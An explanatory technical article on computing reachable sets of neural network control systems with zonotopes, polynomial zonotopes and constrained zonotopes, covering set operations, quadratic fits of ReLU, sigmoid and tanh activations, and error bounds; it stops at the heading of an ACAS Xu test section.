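# Polynomial and constrained zonotopes for reachable sets of neural network controllers

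## What has to be computed when a neural network controls a system?

A neural network control system is a physical system that takes its control input from a neural network. The physical part, such as a car, an aircraft or a pendulum on a cart, is called the plant. Verifying such a system means proving that it avoids unsafe states, or reaches a goal, from every starting state in some set and under every allowed disturbance. Simulation cannot prove this. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note that industry relies on testing a finite set of scenarios because this scales well, but that it gives no formal guarantee.

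Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach, and checks that set against the specification. The reachable states usually form a bent or folded shape, but the sets that are easiest to compute with are convex, which means that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Enclosing the reachable states in a simple convex set therefore loses precision. Polynomial zonotopes and constrained zonotopes, which both extend a simple convex set called the zonotope, reduce this loss.

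### The sampled loop

The controlled system follows a differential equation x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance that can take any value in a known bounded set. The network runs on a digital computer, so it computes an input from the current state only at the times 0, Δt, 2Δt and so on, where Δt is the control period. Each input stays constant until the next sampling time.

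*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks with typical control periods, from a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. The control period is 0.1 seconds for an adaptive cruise controller, 0.2 seconds for a simple model of a car, and one second for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the cruise-control benchmark, a lead car brakes suddenly, and the tool must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 control periods. One of the four competing tools, immrax, ignores the hold and lets the network act continuously, so it solves a slightly different problem.

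The network is usually feedforward, meaning it computes layer by layer. It starts from y₀ = x, and each layer computes yᵢ = μ(Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) from a weight matrix Wᵢ and a bias vector bᵢ. The activation function μ acts on each entry separately, and each entry is one neuron. The most common activations in controllers are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), μ(x) = max(0, x); the sigmoid, μ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ); and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. The last layer often has no activation.

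### Enclosures and proofs

The reachable set at time t contains every state x(t) that some allowed initial state and some allowed disturbance can produce. This set cannot be computed exactly for general nonlinear plants (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*), so tools compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system cannot be in an unsafe state at time t, and if the enclosure lies inside the goal set, every trajectory has reached the goal.

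If the check fails, the system may be either safe or unsafe. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) have their program return only PROVEN or UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN covers both unsafe systems and safe systems whose enclosure is too loose. A loose enclosure can therefore prevent the program from proving that a safe system is safe, but it never produces a false proof.

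Verifying a system that a neural network controls is a closed-loop problem, because the network and the plant act on each other over time. Open-loop verification checks only whether the network's outputs satisfy some property for every input in a given set, for example whether an image classifier keeps its answer under a certain amount of noise. A closed-loop verifier has to solve an open-loop problem in every control period to enclose the set of control inputs, but the verdict also depends on the plant. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a verification tool of that name, tests a neural network cruise controller behind a lead car that starts at 29 to 30 metres per second. The controller was safe with a linear model of the two cars, which its designers had used to train it, but unsafe with a nonlinear model that includes a small friction term.

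### Zonotopes and their arithmetic

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators. It is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The numbers αᵢ are called factors. Flipping the sign of every factor reflects a point through the centre, so a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. It is also convex.

The zonotope with centre (1, 1) and generators (2, 0) and (1, 1) consists of the points (1 + 2α₁ + α₂, 1 + α₂), which fill a parallelogram with corners (4, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2).

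*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gives formulas for the three operations that make up most of reachability analysis. One is a linear map, which multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. If a neuron subtracts the parallelogram's second coordinate from its first, the centre becomes 0 and the generators become 2 and 0, so the neuron's input is 2α₁ and ranges over [−2, 2]. A program that stored only the range of each coordinate, [−2, 4] and [0, 2], would get [−4, 4], because those ranges don't show that α₂ changes both coordinates by the same amount and so cancels in the subtraction.

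The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, the program adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. To allow for a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, it appends (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) to the parallelogram's two generators, so the new set has four. Every further sum lengthens the list, so tools periodically replace a zonotope with a simpler one that contains it.

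The Cartesian product of two sets contains every pair of a point from one and a point from the other. To compute it, the program stacks the centres and pads each generator with zeros in the coordinates of the other set. This is the natural way to combine a set of states with a set of control inputs, but it has a serious drawback in a closed loop, because it also pairs states with inputs that the controller would never compute for them.

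The generator form of a zonotope can be far more compact than a list of its flat faces. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have up to 2·C(p, n−1) faces, where C is the binomial coefficient. For 60 generators in 12 dimensions, the size of an airplane benchmark that Kochdumper and colleagues use, the list could have up to about 685 billion faces, while the generator form has 61 vectors (the center and 60 generators).

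### Where the bends come from

Linear maps, Minkowski sums and Cartesian products turn zonotopes into zonotopes, but activation functions do not. Suppose a layer contains two ReLU neurons with inputs z and −z, where z is the neuron input from the example, with range [−2, 2]. Whenever one output is positive, the other is zero, so the possible output pairs form an L made of two segments, one from the origin to (2, 0) and the other from the origin to (0, 2). The smallest convex set containing this L is a triangle that includes the point (1, 1), where both neurons are active. No input produces that point, but a verifier that uses convex sets must include it.

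The plant's dynamics also curve the set of possible states. In the car model from the competition, the x and y velocities are the speed times the cosine and sine of the heading. Suppose the car starts at the origin with a heading between −0.5 and 0.5 radians and drives 10 metres in a straight line. Its possible end points form an arc from (8.78, −4.79) through (10, 0) to (8.78, 4.79). Any convex set that encloses this arc also contains (8.78, 0), which is 1.22 metres from the nearest real end point. If another vehicle is at that point when the car finishes its drive, a verifier using the convex set cannot rule out a collision, even though none is possible.

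Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) conclude in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that reachable sets of nonlinear systems are usually nonconvex, so a tight enclosure needs either a nonconvex set representation or splitting, which means cutting the set into parts and analysing each separately.

### How looseness in one period feeds the next

Kochdumper and colleagues describe the computation one control period at a time. The program first encloses the image of the current state set under the network, which gives a set of control inputs. It combines the two sets and treats the input as an extra state with derivative zero, since the input does not change during the period. A reachability algorithm for the plant then encloses the states reachable at the end of the period and, separately, those reachable at any time during it. The program drops the input coordinates from the end-of-period set and starts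 the next period from the result. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also alternates between enclosing the network's outputs and enclosing the plant's states, but uses different kinds of sets.

Soundness follows by induction, as Xie and Alanwar prove for discrete-time systems. If the enclosure at step k contains every reachable state, then its image contains the image of the reachable set, so the enclosure at step k + 1 is also valid. Errors persist because the program must propagate the whole enclosure, including spurious states that it cannot distinguish from reachable ones.

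How fast the spurious part grows depends heavily on whether the program keeps track of which input belongs to which state. Suppose a plant's state x becomes x + u each period, the controller computes u = −x/2, and x starts in [−1, 1]. The true set halves every period. A program that takes the Cartesian product of [−1, 1] and the input range [−½, ½] also allows x = 1 together with u = ½, so it gets [−1.5, 1.5] after one period and [−2.25, 2.25] after two. After ten periods, the true set extends about 0.001 on either side of zero and the enclosure about 58. The enclosure is exact in this case if state and input share one factor, x = α and u = −α/2, because their sum is then α/2. Tran and colleagues observed the same effect in practice. With their polyhedron method, the overestimate grew explosively in closed loops. Star sets, a related representation, could eliminate this growth for linear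 plants because they preserve the relation between state and input.

Shared factors do not remove the problem entirely. A program that replaces an activation function with a simpler one has to add the approximation error to the set. The larger set gives each neuron a wider input range in the next period, which usually makes the approximation worse. The plant computation has a similar weakness, the wrapping effect, in which each step encloses the errors of earlier steps. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues knew of no algorithm for nonlinear differential equations that avoids this effect (*Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*).

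### Unstable neurons and the cost of exactness

For ReLU networks, the program can instead avoid approximation altogether. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so if a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side, the program can apply the exact linear rule, either keeping the input or setting it to zero. A neuron is unstable if its input range [l, u] satisfies l < 0 < u. In that case, the program can cut the set at zero and apply the right rule to each part.

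*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with two neurons whose input set surrounds the origin. ReLU leaves the part where both inputs are positive unchanged, collapses the two parts where only one is positive to line segments, and collapses the part where both are negative to the origin. This produces four pieces, and each further unstable neuron can double the count, so a network with v neurons can need up to 2^v convex sets. The networks of ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 ReLU neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

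The count reaches the bound only if every neuron is unstable and every combination of signs occurs, so in practice it can be far lower. Tran and colleagues used an exact method to check one safety property on 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds. A plain zonotope method took 3 seconds but settled only two. For a single pass through a modest network, then, exact computation can be practical, and the faster enclosure can be nearly useless.

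In a closed loop, the number of sets can multiply at every control period. With ten unstable neurons, the first period can produce 1,024 sets, the second about a million and the third about a billion. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, encode all the pieces in a single set description, but its size still grows with the number of unstable neurons, which depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of time steps. Early closed-loop tools merged the pieces into convex hulls or boxes, which according to Kochdumper and colleagues often resulted in a large over-approximation. NNV offers exact analysis only for discrete-time linear plants with piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU.

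Most closed-loop tools therefore work with enclosures. Plain zonotopes are convex, so they cannot follow a curved set closely, and their symmetry makes them looser than necessary even among convex sets. Over the input range [−1, 1], for example, the smallest convex region containing the graph of the ReLU is a triangle of area ½, while the usual zonotope around the graph has area 1. Polynomial zonotopes multiply factors together, which lets the set curve along with the network and the plant. Constrained zonotopes stay convex but impose linear equations on the factors, so they can represent any bounded convex polytope, including that triangle, without splitting the set.

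## How does a polynomial zonotope describe a nonconvex set?

A zonotope scales every generator by a factor of its own. A polynomial zonotope can also scale a generator by a product of factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁², and these products bend the set. It consists of all points

c + m₁g₁ + … + m_h g_h + β₁d₁ + … + β_q d_q,

where mᵢ = α₁^E(1,i) · α₂^E(2,i) · … · α_p^E(p,i), and every αₖ and βⱼ lies between −1 and 1.

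The vector c is the centre, although the set need not be symmetric about it. The vectors g are the dependent generators. The exponent matrix E has one row for each factor α and one column for each dependent generator, and each entry is the power of that factor in the product that multiplies that generator. One α can appear in several products, so changing it can move a point along several generators at once. The vectors d are the independent generators, and each has a factor β that appears nowhere else. If each product is a single α that appears in no other product, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

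### Building a curved set

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the definition with a set in the plane. Its centre is (4, 4), its dependent generators are (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and its only independent generator is (1, 0). The exponent matrix has the rows (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 1). Its columns give the products α₁, α₂ and α₁³α₂, so the set consists of the points

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

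The centre and the terms in α₁ alone and α₂ alone form a parallelogram with corners (7, 6), (5, 2), (1, 2) and (3, 6). The product α₁³α₂ is 1 at the corners where α₁ and α₂ have the same sign and −1 at the other two. The term with this product therefore moves (7, 6) outwards to (9, 8) but (1, 2) inwards to (3, 4), which makes a dent. The other two corners move to (3, 0) and (1, 4). The independent generator widens the shape by 1 to the left and right. The resulting set contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint (1, 2), because its leftmost point at height 2 is (2, 2).

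The simplest curved set needs only one factor. With centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the single row (1, 2) as exponent matrix, the points are (α, α²). They form an arc of a parabola from (−1, 1) through the origin to (1, 1). The arc has no area, while the smallest convex set containing it has area 4/3. If the two generators used different factors, the points would be (α₁, α₂²) and would fill the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1].

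Many curves are not polynomial, so a program has to approximate them and cover the error. The car that drives 10 metres with a heading θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians ends at (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ). Substituting θ = 0.5α and truncating the Taylor series gives (10 − 1.25α², 5α − 0.208α³). The error is below 0.03 metres in the first coordinate and 0.003 in the second, so adding the independent generators (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.003) makes the set enclose the arc. Independent generators typically represent errors like these, whose relation to the state the program does not track.

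Products of factors can also produce straight-edged shapes that a zonotope cannot represent. The points (¼, ¼) + α₁(¼, ¼) + α₂(−¼, ¼) + α₁α₂(−¼, ¼) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kochdumper and Althoff prove that every bounded polytope can be written as a polynomial zonotope.

### Shared factors and identifiers

If two sets share a factor, choosing a point in one restricts the matching point in the other. Kochdumper and Althoff show the benefit of this with the equation x′ = −x + x², an initial state x = α in [−1, 1], and a time step of 1. Their plant algorithm computes a linear part, 0.368α, and a quadratic part, 0.632α². Both depend on the same initial state, so their sum is 0.368α + 0.632α², which ranges over [−0.054, 1].

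A zonotope cannot store α², so the program has to replace it with 0.5 + 0.5α₂, where α₂ is a new factor. The sum then ranges over [−0.368, 1], which is 30% longer after a single step. (Neither sum is the finished result. From x = −1 the system actually moves to about −0.225, and the algorithm adds a further set to cover what the two parts miss.)

A Minkowski sum does not account for factors that the two sets share, whereas the operation Kochdumper and Althoff call "exact addition" does. To match the shared factors, the program assigns each dependent factor a unique integer identifier.

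Suppose one set uses factors 1 and 2, and another uses 2 and 3. The program extends both lists to 1, 2, 3 and fills the missing rows of the exponent matrices with zeros. Neither set changes, because any factor to the power zero is 1. The program then joins the two lists of generators and merges those with the same exponents, so 3α₂² and 2α₂² become 5α₂². For a Minkowski sum, it instead gives every factor a new identifier, so the two sets no longer share any factors.

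The same choice arises when the program combines states with control inputs. The ordinary Cartesian product assigns new identifiers, which brings back the impossible pairs of state and input. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute the input set from the state set, so both have the same dependent factors, and stack the matching generators. If the state is α and the input is −0.5α + 0.1α², the combined set is α(1, −0.5) + α²(0, 0.1), where each state is paired only with its own input.

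Factors also connect a reachable set to the initial set. In the car example, α = 0.5 stands for a heading of 0.25 radians. Inserting this value into the formula gives a small box around (9.69, 2.47), where a car with that heading ends up. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) uses this idea to extract part of an already computed reachable set by evaluating a formula. The paper applies it to finding trajectories that violate a specification, optimising over reachable sets and constructing safe manoeuvres, and reports much shorter computation times in all three.

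### Operations and their costs

Kochdumper and Althoff describe how the number of arithmetic steps in each operation grows with the dimension n. They do not count the copying of lists. They assume that the numbers of generators and factors stay proportional to n, so in practice the program must simplify sets that grow too large. In the table, O(n²) means that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n².

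| Operation | What the program does | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map to m dimensions | Multiplies the centre and all generators by the matrix, keeps the exponents | O(mn²) |
| Minkowski sum with a zonotope | Appends the zonotope's generators as independent ones | O(1) |
| Minkowski sum or ordinary Cartesian product of two polynomial zonotopes | Joins the lists and assigns new identifiers | O(n) |
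| Exact addition | Matches identifiers, joins the lists, merges equal products | O(n² log n) |
| Enclosing zonotope | Gives every product a new factor | O(n²) |
| Quadratic map to m dimensions | Multiplies every pair of generators | O(n³ log n + n³m) |

The quadratic map is the reason to use this representation. Inserting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, so the image of a polynomial zonotope under a polynomial map is again a polynomial zonotope. Take the one-dimensional set 1 + α₁ + 0.5α₂. Its square is

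1 + 2α₁ + α₂ + α₁² + α₁α₂ + 0.25α₂²,

and this is exact. For an activation function, which is not a polynomial, the program first needs a polynomial approximation.

The price is growth. In the example, two generators have become five. Squaring a one-dimensional set with h generators and h separate factors produces h + h(h + 1)/2 generators, or 1,325 for h = 50. Programs limit this growth with independent generators, which they treat more coarsely. Suppose the factor α₂ in the example is an independent factor β. The formula of Kochdumper and colleagues then replaces β, α₁β and β² with separate new factors, and the result is

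1.125 + 2α₁ + α₁² + β₁ + β₂ + 0.125β₃.

This set includes values as low as −2, although no square is negative. The program could have computed the exact result by first turning β into a dependent factor, which does not change the original set. Kochdumper and colleagues choose the enclosure to save computation.

Kochdumper and Althoff define the convex hull of two sets as all line segments from a point in one to a point in the other, and give an exact formula with complexity O(n²) for sets without independent generators. For nonconvex sets, the union of these segments can be smaller than the true convex hull. For example, the segments from the point (0, −1) to the arc (α, α²) do not contain (0, ½), which lies on a line segment between two points of the arc. A program that needs a convex enclosure therefore cannot rely on this formula.

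### Bounding the set

To approximate an activation function, a program needs the smallest and largest input of each neuron. It needs similar bounds to check whether a reachable set stays on the safe side of a limit. For a zonotope, it finds these bounds by adding up absolute values. For a polynomial zonotope, exact bounds require the minimum and maximum of a polynomial in many variables, which can take very long to compute. If every term multiplies two different factors, the extremes lie at corners of the box of factors, and 50 factors give 2^50 corners, or about 10^15. No known algorithm avoids exponential work in the worst case. Kochdumper and colleagues call exact bounds computationally infeasible, especially since the program needs them for every neuron.

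They use a rule that needs much less computation. A product in which all exponents are even lies in [0, 1], and any other product lies in [−1, 1]. For each generator with only even exponents, the program adds half the generator to the centre and half its absolute value to the radius. For every other generator, dependent or independent, it adds the full absolute value to the radius. Applying the same rule but giving each product its own factor yields the enclosing zonotope in the table.

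For the arc (α, α²), the rule gives the exact bounds, [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. But it can give loose bounds even when the polynomial zonotope describes the set exactly. For the set with the dent, it gives [−2, 10] for the first coordinate, but the true range is [0, 10]. To reach −2, α₁, α₂ and α₁³α₂ would all have to be −1, and if α₁ and α₂ are both −1, then α₁³α₂ is +1. For the exact square above, the rule gives [−3, 6.25] instead of [0, 6.25].

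Kochdumper and Althoff name interval arithmetic, Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation as methods for bounding the polynomial, and the tightness of the bounds depends on which is used. Splitting the range of a factor can also tighten them. The box around the car's end points is about [8.72, 10.03] × [−5.22, 5.22], so it contains the other vehicle at (8.78, 0), just as a convex enclosure would. If the program splits the range of α into thirds and bounds each part separately, the middle box starts at 9.83 metres in the first coordinate and the outer boxes stay more than 1.4 metres from zero in the second, so none of them contains the other vehicle. The program only evaluates the same formula on three smaller ranges, so it does not have to repeat the reachability computation.

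### Intersection and union

*Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) lists two operations, intersection and union, whose result need not be a polynomial zonotope. For example, intersecting the arc with the half-plane where the second coordinate is at least ¼ leaves two separate pieces, one with α ≤ −½ and one with α ≥ ½. Together they cannot be a polynomial zonotope, which is always connected because it is the image of a box of factors under a continuous map. Even when the intersection is connected, computing it means restricting the factors to values that satisfy some condition. The definition of a polynomial zonotope does not include such conditions, and adding them gives constrained polynomial zonotopes.

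This is a problem for hybrid systems, whose dynamics switch when the state crosses a boundary called a guard. The program must find the part of the reachable set that touches the guard. Kochdumper and Althoff list three ways to work around the missing operation. The program can intersect an enclosing zonotope with the guard, which loses the curved shape. It can avoid intersections, for example by rescaling time near the guard. If the guard is a level set of a nonlinear function, it can use a specialised method that encloses the intersection in a new polynomial zonotope. They say the best choice depends on the system.

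The gap also rules out the exact treatment of ReLU networks, which cuts the set wherever a neuron's input is zero. Cutting a factor's range is always possible, but the cut usually does not fall where that input is zero.

### From all products to the sparse form

*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) introduced polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear plants without neural networks. Earlier methods replaced the plant's equations with linear ones in each time step and added a set to account for the error. When the reachable set became large, so did this error, and the program had to split the set. The number of sets could then grow exponentially with the number of variables that contribute to the error. Althoff kept the quadratic terms as well as the linear ones. Quadratic terms can make the reachable set nonconvex, so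 a convex representation would have lost the extra accuracy.

His largest test was a biological model of ageing with nine state variables. With polynomial zonotopes, the program covered the whole time horizon in 1,180 seconds without splitting the set. Ordinary zonotopes with the same quadratic method required six parallel computations by the end and took 4,121 seconds. The older linear method required 98 and took 18,316 seconds. The program spent 1,121 of the 1,180 seconds bounding the remaining error of the Taylor expansion with a slow interval library, so the nonconvex sets themselves took little computing time in this case.

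The 2013 form stored a generator for every product of factors up to a fixed total degree, even if the set did not need it. Althoff's test on the Van der Pol oscillator used 20 factors and degree 2, which required 230 dependent generators. At higher degrees the list becomes unmanageable. Kochdumper and Althoff introduced the exponent matrix so that the program stores only the products that occur. In their example, the set of all values of α₁ · … · α₁₉ · α₂₀¹⁰, the sparse form needs one generator, and they report that the older form needs 30,045,015. That figure understates the saving because it includes only products of total degree up to 10. The product in the example has total degree 29, for which the full list would have about 28 trillion entries.

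The program also no longer has to fix the maximum degree in advance, so it need not discard higher powers as soon as they appear. The computational complexity of a quadratic map to n dimensions fell from O(n⁵) to O(n⁴) because the program stores and reuses intermediate matrix products, which looks possible for the older form too.

Kochdumper and Althoff compared three methods on the Van der Pol oscillator with the same settings: zonotopes, the older form with degree 2, and the sparse form. The runs took 9.3, 13.4 and 16.5 seconds, respectively. Although the sparse form was the slowest, it was the only one that proved the stability of the oscillator's cycle without splitting. On a car drivetrain model with 11 state variables, they allowed splitting until each method could prove the specification. Zonotopes took 221 seconds, the older form took 93, and the sparse form, which needed no splitting,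 took 15.

The sparse form is now a standard part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis from the Technical University of Munich. *Manual*, the guide to CORA's 2026 version by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, lists polynomial zonotopes among the toolbox's basic set representations, with intervals, zonotopes and polytopes.

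## How is a polynomial zonotope passed through a neural network?

A polynomial zonotope passes through a layer's weights and biases exactly, but the activation functions need a polynomial approximation. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each neuron's activation function with a quadratic polynomial, map the set through that polynomial, and enlarge the result to cover the largest error the replacement can cause.

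### One layer, step by step

The program works through the network layer by layer. In each layer it takes these steps:

1. For each neuron, it multiplies the current set by the neuron's weights and adds the bias. This gives the set of the neuron's possible inputs.
2. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for those inputs, using the interval rule from the previous section.
3. It chooses a quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that is close to the activation function μ on [l, u].
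4. It maps the neuron's input set through g.
5. It computes a lower and an upper bound for the error μ(x) − g(x) on [l, u].
6. It stacks the results of all neurons into one set. For each neuron, it then shifts the centre by the midpoint of the error interval and adds an independent generator half as long as that interval.

A ReLU neuron needs a fit only if it is unstable, that is, if l < 0 < u.

Take the pair of ReLU neurons from the first section, whose inputs are z and −z with z = 2α. Both inputs range over [−2, 2]. One suitable quadratic is g(x) = (x + 2)²/8, which is never below the ReLU on this interval and exceeds it by at most 0.5, at x = 0. The error μ − g therefore lies in [−0.5, 0]. Inserting 2α and −2α into g gives 0.5 + α + 0.5α² and 0.5 − α + 0.5α². After the program adds the errors, the output set is

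(0.25, 0.25) + α(1, −1) + α²(0.5, 0.5) + β₁(0.25, 0) + β₂(0, 0.25).

The exact outputs form an L along the two axes, and this set is a strip that bends with the L and covers it. On the diagonal, where both outputs are equal, the strip reaches only to (0.5, 0.5), so it excludes the impossible point (1, 1) that every convex enclosure contains. The strip has an area of 2.25, compared with 5 for the zonotope from the usual linear fit and 2 for the smallest convex set around the L, a triangle. It is slightly larger than the triangle because it includes some negative outputs that no ReLU can produce.

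Both neurons use the same α, which can also tighten the range in the next layer. If a neuron there subtracts the second output from the first, the α² terms cancel and the program computes the range [−2.5, 2.5]. The linear fit gives [−3, 3], and the true range is [−2, 2].

Besides the fitting error, looseness comes from the quadratic map, which replaces products involving independent factors with new factors, and from the bounds l and u, which are often too wide. Wide bounds can add error unnecessarily. For example, the set of squares in the previous section contains only values from 0 to 6.25, which a ReLU neuron passes through unchanged. But the interval rule gives [−3, 6.25], so the program fits a quadratic on that interval and adds an error interval of width 1.08.

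### Fitting the ReLU

For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, Kochdumper and colleagues derive a quadratic from three conditions: g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u. The curve starts flat at the left end of the interval and meets the ReLU again at the right end. Their three coefficients simplify to

g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1] this is 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. For negative x, the error is −0.25(x + 1)², which falls from 0 to −0.25. For positive x, it is x − 0.25(x + 1)² = −0.25(x − 1)², which rises from −0.25 back to 0. The error lies in [−0.25, 0], so the ReLU graph lies in a curved band of vertical width 0.25.

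The linear alternative comes from earlier work on plain zonotopes and uses the slope u/(u − l) of the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The band between that line and the parallel line through the origin has width −lu/(u − l). The fit runs along the middle of the band, so the error ranges from lu/(2(u − l)), which is negative, to −lu/(2(u − l)). The paper gives these two bounds with their signs interchanged, and makes the same mistake in the linear fit of the sigmoid and tanh. On [−1, 1] the linear band has width 0.5, twice that of the quadratic band.

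This advantage shrinks when u is much larger than |l|, and the quadratic becomes looser than the linear fit once u exceeds about 4.4 times |l|. If u ≥ |l|, the error of the quadratic ranges from −ul²/(u − l)² to (u + l)²/(4u). The upper bound grows roughly like u/4, whereas the width of the linear band never exceeds |l|. On [−1, 9], for example, most of the ReLU's graph is a straight line, and the parabola falls up to 1.78 below it. When |l| is larger than u, the quadratic stays tighter, but only slightly if the difference is large.

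Kochdumper and colleagues also fit quadratics by least-squares regression. They choose the three coefficients that minimise the average squared difference from the activation function at N evenly distributed points in [l, u], with N = 10 in their experiments. The following table gives the width of the error band for each fit. The regression values assume evenly spaced points that include both ends of the interval.

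| Input interval | Linear fit | Quadratic from the three conditions | Quadratic by regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| [−1, 9] | 0.90 | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| [−9, 1] | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Regression has the narrowest error band in every row, but Kochdumper and colleagues observed that for ReLU networks the quadratic from the three conditions usually gave a tighter enclosure of the network's output. This is likely in part because the next layer's interval rule treats α and α² as if they were unrelated. Suppose the input of a ReLU neuron is α itself. Regression gives about 0.43α² + 0.5α + 0.10, and the interval rule bounds the neuron's output by [−0.5, 1.07]. The flatter quadratic 0.25α² + 0.5α + 0.25 has a wider error band but gives [−0.5, 1], as does the linear fit. So for a single neuron under this rule, the quadratic term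 doesn't tighten the bounds. Its benefit comes from the shape of the whole set and from terms that cancel when later neurons combine several outputs.

No fit is best everywhere, so Kochdumper and colleagues suggest computing several and keeping the one with the smallest error. A linear fit creates no new products of factors, which slows the growth of the set in deep networks. They leave open how to choose the kind of fit for each layer automatically.

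### Fitting the sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and tanh are smooth, so a program can also use a Taylor expansion around the midpoint m of the input interval:

g(x) = μ(m) + μ′(m)(x − m) + ½μ″(m)(x − m)².

This quadratic is very accurate near m but can be inaccurate at the ends of the interval. Regression spreads its error over the whole interval, and Kochdumper and colleagues found that it usually performs better than the Taylor expansion.

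The linear fit for the sigmoid and tanh uses the smaller of the slopes at the ends of the interval, a₂ = min(μ′(l), μ′(u)). Both functions are steepest at zero and flatten on either side, so their slope is at least a₂ throughout the interval. The difference μ(x) − a₂x therefore never decreases, and it has its minimum at l and its maximum at u. If the line's intercept is midway between these two values, the error lies between −r and r, where r = ½(μ(u) − μ(l) − a₂(u − l)).

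For tanh, the fits have these band widths:

| Input interval | Linear fit | Taylor expansion | Regression with 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| [0, 2] | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

On [−1, 1], the quadratic terms are zero for both the Taylor expansion and regression, because tanh is symmetric about the origin. Regression gives the line 0.82x, so it improves on the linear fit only through a better slope. The linear fit's slope of 0.42 makes its error easy to bound but much larger than necessary. On [0, 2], the quadratic term matters because tanh bends in only one direction.

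Raising the degree of the Taylor expansion does not make it accurate on wide intervals. Xie and Alanwar explain this by the sigmoid's poles, points in the complex plane where it becomes infinite, which lie at a distance of π above and below zero. A Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs closer to zero than the poles, so the limit is about 3.14 for the sigmoid and half that for tanh. On [−4, 4], the largest error of the sigmoid's Taylor polynomial is 0.82 at degree 4, 2.1 at degree 8 and 700 at degree 32, although the sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1.

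Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev interpolation, which makes the polynomial equal the function at points across the interval, with more of them near the ends. Its errors on [−4, 4] are 0.031 at degree 4 and 0.0018 at degree 8.

### Proving the error bound

The enclosure is valid only if the error bounds hold for every input in [l, u], including inputs where the program never evaluated the function.

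For the ReLU, the program can find the extremes of the error exactly. The error is −a₁x² − a₂x − a₃ on [l, 0] and −a₁x² + (1 − a₂)x − a₃ on [0, u]. Each piece is a parabola, so its extremes lie at its ends or where its slope is zero, which is at x = −a₂/(2a₁) on the left and x = (1 − a₂)/(2a₁) on the right. The program evaluates the error at l, 0 and u, and at each zero-slope point that falls inside its piece, then takes the smallest and largest values.

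For the sigmoid and tanh, Kochdumper and colleagues sample the error at evenly spaced points and use a limit on its slope to cover the gaps. The slope of the activation function lies between 0 and M, where M is ¼ for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. The slope of the quadratic changes linearly, so its smallest and largest values, s_min and s_max, occur at the ends of the interval. The slope of the error μ − g therefore lies between −s_max and M − s_min, and its absolute value is at most

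L = max(|s_max|, |M − s_min|).

If neighbouring points are at most δ/L apart, the error at any input differs by at most δ from the error at a neighbouring point. Adding δ to the largest sampled error and subtracting it from the smallest gives bounds that hold on the whole interval. Kochdumper and colleagues use δ = 0.001. For the regression fit to tanh on [0, 2], L is about 1.09, so this one neuron requires roughly 2,200 points.

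The paper's formula for the spacing uses M − s_max but should use M − s_min. For a tanh fit whose slope runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the correct L is 1.2, but the printed formula gives 0.5. The points would then be 2.4 times too far apart in this example, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Chebyshev interpolation needs no sampling to bound its error if a formula bounds the function's derivatives. For degree N, the standard derivative bound on the error is 2^N times smaller than the one for a Taylor polynomial, or four times smaller for a quadratic. Xie and Alanwar compute several valid bounds for each neuron and use the smallest.

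### The ACAS Xu test

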